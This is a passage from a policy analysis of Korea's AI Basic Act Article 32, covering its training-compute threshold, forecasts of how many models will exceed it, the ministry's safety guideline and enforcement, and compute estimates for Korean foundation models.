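ITIF's proposal would remove the training-compute threshold that determines which AI systems are covered by Article 32's duty to identify and reduce risks. It names no replacement, so the duty would either apply to every AI system or lapse. Testing after release would also come too late if a developer had already published a dangerous model's parameters for anyone to download.

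CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected to the threshold in October 2025, although it conceded that the duties were "not onerous". It cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model it considered as capable as models Korea would cover. DeepSeek's published figures of 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, or 3% of the threshold.

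DeepSeek compared its model with GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than ten times as much compute for similar ability. This supports CCIA's point about efficiency, but the example is weaker than it looks because GPT-4o is also below Korea's threshold.

### The case for counting compute

Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts because they know roughly how many chips they will use and for how long. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold can therefore prompt a risk assessment before training, whereas people often learn what a system can do only after training or even release. Article 32 makes little use of this advantage because it does not require developers to tell the ministry about a planned run.

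A developer also can't easily deceive itself about how much compute it used. Safety test results depend on which questions the testers ask and how hard they push, and a company in a hurry to release a model can stop looking too soon. The company's invoices and logs, by contrast, show how many chips it used and for how long. It could choose a favourable counting method close to the threshold, but it could not honestly mistake 10^26 for 10^24. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the power to pause the largest training runs, adds that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. A compute count doesn't require anyone to identify the danger in advance.

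The threshold spares small firms because reaching it is expensive. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million, before salaries and failed experiments. More firms could reach the threshold as computing gets cheaper. If the price per operation fell by 90%, the same run would cost $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

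*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, accepts much of this case. It notes that developers can measure compute by established methods and estimate it in advance, and that data-centre operators may be able to verify it. But it shares several of ITIF's objections and concludes that policymakers should not use training compute alone. It considers thresholds based on risk tests promising, though it sees practical problems with those too.

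### How many models pass 10^26

If computing keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how fast. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, then 30% in the following two years. They divided that compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. These are their median forecasts, with 90% intervals for the Korean threshold:

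| Year | Models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | 90% interval | Models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 3–11 | 45 | 14 |
| 2026 | 24 | 12–38 | 77 | 15 |
| 2027 | 47 | 27–81 | 117 | 16 |
| 2028 | 81 | 45–148 | 165 | 15 |

When Kumar and Manning published the forecast in April 2025, estimates put only two public models above 10^26. They checked their method against the known totals for 2020 to 2023, and every total fell within the 90% interval. This check provides limited reassurance because they had used data from the same years to build the model.

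Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and reaches a similar answer. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimates how many other models will come close. Its median estimate is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The uncertainty is large, with 61 models by 2030 in the low scenario and 528 in the high one.

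Both forecasts count models worldwide, including some that nobody will offer in Korea. Epoch AI also counts each large training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it. Article 32 applies to systems, and the decree adds two conditions (advanced technology and a wide, serious risk), so the number of covered systems could be well above or below the forecasts, but the upward trend would probably be similar.

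Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If a law covered only models within a factor of ten of that run, the number of new models covered each year would stay between 14 and 16 in their median forecast. A ministry could plan its staffing around that number, but it would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers rarely publish. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but calls the estimate speculative. The probable range, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, includes Korea's fixed threshold, so it is unclear whether the model meets even that.

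A moving threshold would also exempt a model from the safety duties once a competitor trained a bigger one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before.

### How well compute predicts ability

Training compute is a fairly good guide to general ability among models built with similarly efficient methods. Epoch AI showed this indirectly, using models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each of several standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It then hid one model's compute at a time and estimated it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate was 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

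An error of that size matters close to the threshold, but a model trained with a hundred times less compute would rarely be mistaken for one above it. However, Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models, which may not follow the same curve. The tests also do not measure skill at hacking or making weapons. A developer could train two equally knowledgeable models and teach only one of them to refuse dangerous requests.

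The relationship also changes over time. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) studied the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks. The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri notes that some developers may have tuned their models to do well on the benchmarks without making them much more useful.

A model one-tenth the size of another can take just as much compute to train. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. So does training a model with 7 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Developers have often improved small models by training them on more tokens, so Puri's figures overstate how quickly a given level of ability becomes achievable below a compute threshold.

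They are still evidence against a threshold as high as Korea's. Puri also simulated attacks using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 556 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 FLOP, so Article 32 would almost certainly not cover any of them. Puri divided past disinformation campaigns, phishing, voice-cloning frauds and deepfakes into pieces of text, sound and image, then measured the computing needed to generate each piece. Ten old data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, could have run any of the campaigns.

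Puri concedes that such small models have not been fully proven good enough for these attacks. The harms in the simulation are also mostly frauds and deceptions, so it does not show whether a small model could help someone shut down a power grid.

Lowering the threshold far enough to catch these models would also affect legitimate work. Puri measured ordinary workloads, including protein-structure prediction and call-centre transcription, and each needed more computing than any of the simulated campaigns, so any compute limit low enough to stop the attacks would also restrict those workloads. The decree's risk condition could exempt harmless systems from a much lower threshold, but thousands of developers would first have to assess whether their systems were harmless.

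### Efficiency, distillation and reasoning

As training methods improve and models need less compute, a fixed threshold covers the first models with a dangerous ability but misses later ones. Suppose such an ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls by two-thirds each year. After about eight months, another developer could reach the same ability with less than 10^26 FLOP. After three years, 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough.

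In this example, Article 32 would require the first developer to look for the danger and report the results, which could give the ministry a few months' warning before smaller developers caught up. It would not require the smaller developers to do anything. The warning would be useful only if the ministry used that time to act.

Distillation can shorten training. A developer has a large model produce answers, then trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model can acquire much of the large model's ability without going through the same training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as separating ability from the original training run.

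The compact coding agent from the previous section, trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, learned partly from a larger model's solutions. If that larger model had 400 billion active parameters and wrote 10 trillion of the training tokens, writing them would have taken about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding this would bring the agent's total to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the threshold. To get the agent over it, the ministry would have to count the larger model's own training too, perhaps again for every small model that learned from it, which would be a strange way to measure training compute.

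Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, also takes little compute, typically less than 1% of that used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper also cites the researcher Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The compute a model spends on reasoning during use does not count towards Article 32, though the training that teaches it to reason at length presumably does. A model can write out many intermediate steps before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, while a hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each take 2 × 10^18, which is 10,000 times as much. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute-threshold regimes and found that none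 imposes duties based on compute spent during use.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining the two in a weighted sum of logarithms, which could look like this:

S = a log(training compute) + b log(compute at use)

where *a* and *b* set how much each kind of compute counts. If *b* were half of *a*, using 100 times as much compute to answer a question would raise the score as much as ten times as much training. This is closer to how reasoning models work, but it gives up the main advantage of a training threshold. Customers decide how much compute to spend on a problem, so a developer could not know the score before release, and the same model would have a different score for each customer.

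### How far the other two conditions help

The decree's other conditions address about half of ITIF's complaint. ITIF worried that a compute test would cover harmless systems, and the risk condition excludes those regardless of training compute. The technology condition slightly resembles Kumar and Manning's moving threshold, but it doesn't set a number. If the forecasts are right, these conditions will matter more each year, because more of the models trained with over 10^26 FLOP will be far behind the best ones.

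The risk condition also brings in a system's capabilities, which ITIF and CCIA would rather use as the test. CCIA had wanted all three conditions in the decree instead of a lower-level rule, and the ministry appears to have put them there.

Neither condition can bring in a small model, however dangerous, so Article 32 would still miss ITIF's powerful vision model and CCIA's DeepSeek example.

Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, raised a broader version of this problem at a seminar on 1 October 2026. Choi argued that neither the high-impact category nor the compute-based one can adequately manage the risks of frontier AI, because its range of uses and unpredictability are growing so fast (서, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*).

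One remedy is to keep the threshold and also allow dangerous models below it to be designated, as the EU does and as Kim Sung-won's August bill would do in Korea. Japan is considering a rule based on dangerous uses. According to *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Cabinet Office working group published a draft outline on 18 November 2026 that would require safety measures and reports to the government from providers of high-performance AI that could be misused for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons.

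Rules based on a model's capabilities could cover a small model, but someone would first have to find out what it can do. A developer that avoided testing might never learn that it was covered.

### Whether Korea could rely on testing

ITIF's alternative depends on a public body with the staff, computers and access to test many systems. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026), based on an October 2026 visit to the AI Safety Institute, described the institute as building a national system for safety evaluation. At the October seminar, Lee Han-ul of the security firm AIM Intelligence said that Korea needed to be able to assess and control AI models independently.

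In 2027, the ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on AI safety and trust, according to budget plans obtained by Lee Joo-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, and reported in 박 (2026), *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. With a safety budget this small, the institute would have to choose what to test, and a compute threshold is one cheap way to choose.

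Compute therefore works better as a first filter than as the whole test. By Kumar and Manning's figures, a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have picked out a median of 77 models worldwide by the end of 2026, compared with 24 at Korea's threshold. Even then, the ministry would need the power to apply the safety duties to a small model when a test or an accident revealed a danger.

### The ministry's study group

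The ministry launched a study group on improving the Act on 31 March 2026, about two months after it took effect. Lee (2026), in *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*, describes the group as a forum for industry, academia and civil society. DigitalToday reported that it had more than 40 experts in three subcommittees, one for academia and the legal system, one for industry and one for civil society. The group was to identify problems in the first half of the year and work out improvements in the second.

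BSA, a member of the group, asked the ministry in August to delay a notice on the safety duties until the group had finished. It said it expected the group to review whether cumulative compute was still the right criterion, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and which companies should bear them. These are BSA's expectations, not an official agenda, and BSA had already asked the ministry in 2025 to drop the compute test.

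By September, a linked working group had begun turning the discussions into legal text and was also looking at newer subjects such as AI agents and robots (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before creating new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). A new rule for dangerous small models would therefore more likely be an amendment to the Act than a separate law.

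Amending the decree would be enough to change the compute threshold. But cumulative training compute is written into Article 32 itself, so the National Assembly would have to vote to drop the compute test, as ITIF proposes, or to extend the article to models below any threshold.

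## What covered companies must do since January 2026

Article 32 took effect on 22 January 2026, and the ministry released its safety guideline the same day. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* describes the guideline as a revisable reference document that covers who must comply, how to find and reduce "reasonably foreseeable" risks, how to handle incidents and how to submit the results. The guideline is the most detailed document the ministry has finished on Article 32.

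A customer that substantially modifies a covered system takes on the developer's duties. Eichen gives the guideline's examples of such changes: retraining at least a third of the parameters (the article has "retaining", presumably a misprint), fine-tuning that alters the system's scope or risks, changing its architecture, building it into a high-impact AI, or moving it to a setting that expands its use. A software firm that builds someone else's covered system into a loan-screening tool could therefore become responsible under Article 32, even if it did no training itself.

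### Finding the risks

A covered developer must have a programme for managing risks to life, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's lifecycle. According to Eichen's summary of the guideline, the developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse. It draws on research, past incidents and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave.

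A hypothetical general-purpose assistant took 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train and can find unknown flaws in software that hospitals use. Its developer could read research on how people get past similar models' refusals and study past break-ins by people using AI agents. Red-teamers could build a copy of a hospital's network and test how far into it the assistant can get.

A list of dangerous questions would be a poor substitute for that last test. Kim Myung-joo, who heads the AI Safety Institute, told 김 in November 2026 that testers learn little from fixed questions about what an AI agent will do. They have to watch it use tools in a virtual environment until it finishes the task. For cyberattacks, they have to follow it from the first flaw it finds to the system it is trying to reach, which takes more time and computing than giving it separate security puzzles.

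Kim also warned that the same AI can get different safety results in English and in Korean. A foreign developer that tests only in English might miss a request that the AI refuses in English but carries out in Korean.

Some risks arise well before or after these tests. At the design stage, the developer decides how much attack code to include in the training data. When it retires the assistant years later, it still has copies of the parameters to delete or guard, and customers may have built the assistant into equipment that will stop working without it.

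### Assessing and reducing them

The developer must then decide which risks matter most. The guideline lists five factors to consider: severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability. Eichen adds that the developer must document its assessments and update them every quarter. The assessors should come from several disciplines and work independently of the development, business and marketing teams, whose staff usually want the product released on time. Few companies that can afford 10^26 FLOP would lack the staff for this. The assessors may still be employees, and Eichen mentions no requirement for an outside auditor.

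Eichen gives no formula for combining the factors, and the choice of formula can change the ranking. Suppose the developer scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Help with attacks on hospitals gets 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, for a score of 10, while wrong advice about medicine doses gets 3 and 4, for a score of 12. The dosing error ranks first, although an attack could hurt far more people at once. If the developer instead puts every risk with a severity of 5 at the top, the order is reversed. Both methods consider severity and likelihood, so the ministry would have to look at the reasoning behind the ranking as well as the scores.

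The developer then needs suitable measures for each risk and a process for approving them, with stricter approval for greater risks. A team leader might approve a better warning about medicine doses, while the board decides how to address attacks on hospitals. The developer could train the assistant to refuse requests for help with such attacks, limit its security tools to customers with verified identities, or remove those tools.

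After taking these measures, the developer repeats the assessment to confirm that they worked. If the red team succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts before the assistant was retrained and in 4 of 100 afterwards, the retraining clearly helped. Someone still has to decide whether 4% is acceptable for a product with millions of users, since an attacker can keep trying.

Even if all 100 of the red team's attempts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). This limit comes from the usual statistical rule of dividing 3 by the number of attempts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 attempts with no successes. The calculation also assumes that real attackers use the same methods as the testers.

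The guideline lets the developer decide whether to release a system. Eichen's summary includes stricter approval at higher levels of risk, but no level at which the developer must withhold the system. A board could in principle approve releasing the assistant at 4% and document its reasons. The ministry would then have to argue that the word "mitigate" in Article 32 requires more.

### Watching for incidents

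Article 32's other main duty covers failures of prevention. The developer must define what it will treat as a safety incident, then monitor continuously for incidents and early warning signs. Eichen describes a safety incident as an event that significantly affects life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. The guideline's examples include harmful or illegal outputs, leaks of personal information, major malfunctions, loss of control, and physical or social harm from the AI's output.

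A sudden increase in accounts using the assistant to scan other people's networks could be a warning sign, days before any hospital notices a break-in. The developer needs a dedicated response team with several kinds of expertise and enough independence to act against the company's commercial interests. The team must also be able to call in outside experts. The developer should have a procedure for each stage, from recognising an incident to reviewing it afterwards, and everyone who works on the system at any point in its life needs training in them.

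Baker Botts gives a more practical list in its summary of the September 2025 drafts. Companies should monitor in real time, grade incidents by severity, stop or roll back a faulty release if necessary, notify users and report to the ministry. Afterwards they should investigate the cause and update their list of known risks. The drafts also relate these steps to existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A developer that already follows one of these frameworks should therefore be able to reuse much of its work.

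The response team can do little without good logs of the instructions an AI received and the actions it took. Kim told 김 that investigators need these logs to tell a harmful instruction from a mistake by the AI. If an attacker told the assistant to lock a hospital's patient records, the developer should look at its refusals and account checks. If the hospital's own staff asked the assistant to tidy a server and it deleted the records, it probably had too much access. Kim would require human approval before an agent deletes important files or spends money.

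### Submitting the results

The Act requires companies to submit the results of both duties to the minister but sets no deadline. The ministry proposed a timetable in its draft notice of September 2025, and the January guideline kept only part of it.

| Event | Draft notice, September 2025 | Guideline, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company determines that its system is covered | Submit within three months | Submit within three months |
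| Material change or new risk | Submit within one month | Submit within one month if a change increases risk or new risks emerge |
| Serious incident | Report within seven days | First report within 24 hours |
| Later years | Submit every year | No yearly submission in Eichen's summary; quarterly updates to the risk assessment |

The draft notice's timetable comes from Baker Botts, and the guideline's from Eichen. A yearly submission would have kept the ministry informed about a system even if it never changed or had an accident. According to Eichen, the guideline lets companies keep the quarterly updates internal unless they reveal a new risk.

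Both timetables start when the company reaches its own conclusion about the system. A company that decides on 1 March has until 1 June, while one that waits until 1 September has until 1 December, even if both finished training on the same day. A company that never decides has no deadline. The ministry could fix this by counting from the end of training or from release, which are easier to date.

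The ministry seems never to have adopted the September 2025 draft notice. On 27 January 2026, five days after the Act took effect, Cooley still expected later rules and guidelines to provide the details. In August, BSA commented on a new draft notice. The draft's Korean title calls it a proposal to "enact" a notice, but the word would probably be "amend" if an earlier notice had been in force. BSA also described Article 32 as resting on the Act, the decree and a non-binding guideline. ZDNet Korea's 14 November account of the duties mentioned the Act and the decree, but no notice. No evidence of adoption had emerged by early December.

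Companies therefore had a legal duty to submit their results but no binding deadline or form. A company that filed after five months would have missed the guideline's date without clearly breaking the law, but one that never filed would be in a weaker position. It could still argue that it was waiting for the minister to issue the filing rules that Article 32(3) requires. That argument would be harder to make for the other duties, since a company can look for risks and set up an incident team without an official form.

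The guideline's provisions on quarterly updates and independent assessors are not binding either. The ministry could reasonably object if a company did no risk assessment at all, but would find it harder to object if the company did a thorough one every six months instead of every quarter.

### An invented developer's first year

The assistant's developer finishes training on 2 March 2026. On 16 March, its engineers and lawyers conclude that the system meets all three of the decree's conditions, and they record the date. Under the guideline, the company has until 16 June to submit its documents.

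The independent assessors begin with the red team's results. They rank attacks on hospitals as the greatest risk, and the board approves retraining the assistant and checking the identity of customers who want the security tools. A second round of tests goes better, so the company releases the assistant on 20 April, eight weeks before the filing date. On 10 June it sends the ministry its risk management documents and a description of its incident response system.

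In June, the company updates its risk assessment and finds nothing new. On 1 September, it releases a version of the assistant that can work unattended for a whole day. The assessors then discover that this version completes attacks that the earlier one stopped halfway through. This increases the risk, so the company must file again by 1 October. The lifecycle duty implies that the company should have tested the new version before releasing it.

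On 9 November, three hospitals report that attackers have used the assistant to lock their patient records, and two postpone operations. The company blocks the attackers' accounts, withdraws the September version and warns its customers. The guideline calls for a first report to the ministry by 10 November, whereas the draft notice would have given the company until 16 November to report. The response team then uses the logs to find out how the attackers got past the identity checks.

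### What the ministry can do with a submission

Under Article 32, the minister's only specified task is to receive the results. Officials can read them and ask questions, but the company does not need their approval and can keep selling the system while they do so. Companies have some reason to report less than they know, because a thorough submission may attract more attention than a vague one by showing officials exactly where to look.

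Kim told 김 that the AI Safety Institute provides evidence but neither approves nor stops releases. Companies and the government decide whether to release a system or restrict a dangerous function. The institute has evaluated AI for the internet company Kakao before its use, but it has no guaranteed access to other developers' models. Kim said companies do not grant access just because the institute wants to test something, and that Korea needs to obtain it through diplomacy and law. Without that access, the ministry has to rely mostly on developers' own accounts of their tests.

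If the ministry suspects a breach, it can investigate under Article 40. In the hospital case, it could ask for the red team's results and the minutes of the board meeting that approved the release. If it found that nobody had assessed the September version in advance, it could order the company to assess every later version before release. It might go further and order the company to suspend the unattended mode until the company had reduced the risk, though a court might have to decide how far the power to stop a violation extends.

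A company that breaches Article 32 can be fined up to 30 million won under the Act only if it also disobeys a corrective order. Shin & Kim (2026) list sanctions for breaching the transparency duties, the high-impact duties and the domestic representative rule, but none for Article 32. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) describes a similar process for high-impact AI, in which a company faces a fine only after it fails to follow a formal order.

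A company that obeyed its first order promptly could therefore have neglected its safety duties for years at no cost in fines.

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced in a November 2025 press release that it would not impose fines for at least a year. According to Shin & Kim, this grace period now also covers investigations and corrective orders. The ministry will investigate only in highly exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. It has also opened a help desk to advise companies on how to comply.

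Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during this period. The two accounts are compatible because the ministry has kept this power but promised to use it very rarely. The attack on the three hospitals might be serious enough for an exception, but a missed filing almost certainly would not be. The period will last until at least 22 January 2027, and the ministry can extend it.

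### Whether the law has any bite

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece about the September 2025 draft decree, is the best-known version of this criticism. Min, a privacy lawyer, argues that the government first postponed the law's consequences and then reduced its reach. Ministry documents described the fine-free period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min also points to the low maximum fine and to a compute threshold ten times the EU's, which very few models would meet.

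The maximum fine is about 0.01% of the cost of training the assistant, which would be about $194 million at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. With 35,000 chips running, the developer would spend the amount of the fine in 17 minutes. By comparison, California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Civil society groups made a similar complaint about the draft decree as a whole, calling the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry representatives said it would harm Korea's competitiveness (Sangeun Lee, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*). On 21 December 2025, the National Human Rights Commission recommended improvements to the draft. In a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, civil society groups backed the commission and called the government's approach biased towards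 industry.

The ministry believes Korea should regulate as little as necessary while its AI industry grows. In September 2026, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called for responsible development instead of a slower pace, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026). The ministry says the grace period is meant to limit confusion and give companies time to prepare. Those reasons are sound for most of the Act. When the safety guideline was released, covered companies were already subject to the law, but the notice that should have settled the details did not exist.

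But the argument for a grace period is weakest for Article 32. A small firm that has to label its chatbot's pictures may well need a year to work out the rules, but a developer that can spend more than $100 million on a training run has lawyers and safety staff. If it sells in Europe or California, it also already has similar duties there. The ministry could have started enforcing Article 32 sooner and kept the grace period for the other duties, with little added burden on ordinary Korean businesses.

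Min overstates the case in one respect, because a law can change what companies do without large fines. A developer that follows the guideline will have assessors outside the product team, a tested incident procedure and a written record of what it knew before release. An order to withdraw a profitable feature could also matter far more than a 30 million won fine to a company that wants to keep the Korean government as a customer. But these pressures work best on companies that already intend to comply, and a company willing to defy the order would still face only the small fine.

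Min expects real oversight to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which has an established regulator. That law could deal with an assistant that leaks medical records, but it would be much less useful against one that helps someone shut down a power station, because that harm need not involve personal data.

The ministry can decide when to end the grace period, but only the National Assembly can raise the maximum fine, because it is set in the Act.

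## Whether any Korean model reaches the threshold

No Korean model with published training figures comes close to the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A.X K1 has the highest training compute among them, and SK Telecom budgeted about 2.5% of the threshold for it. LG AI Research may have used more compute for its newest model, but to reach the threshold it would have needed over twenty times as much training text as any Korean rival has reported using.

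### The national foundation model project

Most of Korea's large models come from a single government competition, the national foundation model project, which the ministry launched in 2025. The project supplies chips to a few teams and eliminates the weakest at each stage. On 18 August 2026, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage advanced to the third stage, and Motif Technologies was eliminated.

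Officials and companies discuss the size of these models as a matter of catching up with foreign rivals. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said on 18 August that LG had to make its model much larger to compete at the frontier, and that small models alone would not close the gap (박, 2026, *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"*). On 2 October Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science and ICT, told reporters that Korea could hardly reach the frontier by giving each team 1,000 chips (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Three weeks later the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the National Assembly that a separate frontier project would supply 10,000 or more chips (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*).

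None of these statements mentions Article 32 or the threshold. A developer below the threshold has no duty to announce it, so whether a model reaches the threshold has to be worked out from its specifications.

### Estimates for the largest models

All four second-stage models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 activates 37 billion of its 750 billion parameters, according to 서's (2026) comparison, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, which also gives Motif's figure. The first K-EXAONE activated 23 billion of its 236 billion, according to its full model name in *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a paper on testing web-browsing agents. The other figures come from SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

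The estimates below use the 6ND formula with active parameters. Those for the LG and Motif models use an assumed 20 trillion training tokens, which is the number Upstage gives for its first Solar Open model and the highest in any of these developers' reports.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold | Increase needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
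| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.0% | 50-fold |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7% | 59-fold |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10^23 | 0.9% | 111-fold |
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 23 billion | 20 trillion (assumed) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8% | 36-fold |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 37 billion | 20 trillion (assumed) | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.4% | 23-fold |
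| Motif 3 Beta (Motif) | 13 billion | 20 trillion (assumed) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6% | 64-fold |

LG more than tripled the total size of K-EXAONE between the two versions, but the active parameters grew only 1.6-fold. The growth in total size makes LG's progress towards the threshold look twice as fast as it was.

The formula's estimate for A.X K1 can be checked against the hardware figures SK Telecom reported. The company planned to run 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days, with each doing 3.84 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 29% more than the formula gives. SK Telecom later expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips. If it had used all of them for the full 75 days, the total would still have been only 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

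The plan for A.X K2 was to use 512 newer B200 chips for about 70 days. To process the 8.2 trillion tokens of the main training stage in that time, each chip had to do about 5.2 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The B200's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is roughly 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Even if all 512 chips had run at that peak for all 70 days, they would have done 1.4 × 10^25 operations, 14% of the threshold.

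The training compute of the first Solar Open model is harder to estimate. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 102 billion total parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. If the model used every parameter for every token, training would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Like the others, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the real figure must be much lower.

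The word "cumulative" in Article 32 could plausibly include the training of an earlier model on which a new one is built. *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026) reports, based on the model's documentation, that LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by "upcycling", which means enlarging an existing model, starting from its trained parameters. If that model was the first K-EXAONE, the combined total would be 7.2 × 10^24, or 7% of the threshold.

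Upstage raises a similar question, because it trained twelve specialist models and then trained a single model to imitate them all. For Solar Open 2 to reach the threshold, each specialist would have had to use nine times as much compute as the table gives for Solar Open 2 itself. The compute for all six models in the table, plus the upper limit for the first Solar Open, adds up to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold for a single system.

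Naver was not among the four second-stage teams, so 서's comparison doesn't include its figures. A Naver model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have needed 833 billion active parameters to reach the threshold, more than K-EXAONE 2.0 has in total. Naver would have had good reason to announce a model that large.

A Korean company could also come under Article 32 by substantially modifying a covered foreign model, without doing a large training run of its own.

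### The chips and time needed

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the threshold. Its slowest speed, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, is close to the speed SK Telecom assumed for A.X K1.

| Chips | 4 × 10^14 per second each | 10^15 per second each | 3.5 × 10^15 per second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (the A.X K2 plan) | 15.5 years | 6.2 years | 1.8 years |
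| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 3.2 years | 331 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 116 days | 33 days |

The three teams in the current stage each have about 1,000 chips for the second half of 2026. The ministry values this at about 40 billion won per team, based on six months' rent (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). At the speed implied for A.X K2, 1,000 B200 chips would do 8.1 × 10^24 operations in six months, or 8% of the threshold. At the ministry's price, reaching the 10^26 threshold would cost around 500 billion won (about $370 million). That exceeds the earlier estimate of $139 million because the ministry's figure works out to nearly $7 per chip-hour, while the earlier estimate assumed a slower chip at $2.

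The two finalists are each due to get 1,000 chips for all of 2027. A team that used them only for a single training run could add about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP that year. If LG built each new model on the previous one and counted all the compute since the first K-EXAONE, its total would reach about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2027, a third of the threshold. Even this is an overestimate, because teams also need chips for experiments and failed runs.

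Computing power limits these teams more than the supply of text does. SK Telecom gathered about 16.2 trillion tokens for A.X K2 but trained on roughly half of them, because it lacked the chips and time to train on more. Upstage cut its pool from 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion, though it says it did this mainly to improve the data.

In June 2026 the ministry also chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice to provide 10,000 of the latest chips under a budget of about 2 trillion won (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). A single developer using all of them could cross the threshold in well under a year. But the ministry is buying them to support the Korean AI industry as a whole, so they will be divided among three providers and many users instead of being used for one training run.

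### The August 2026 review and the frontier project

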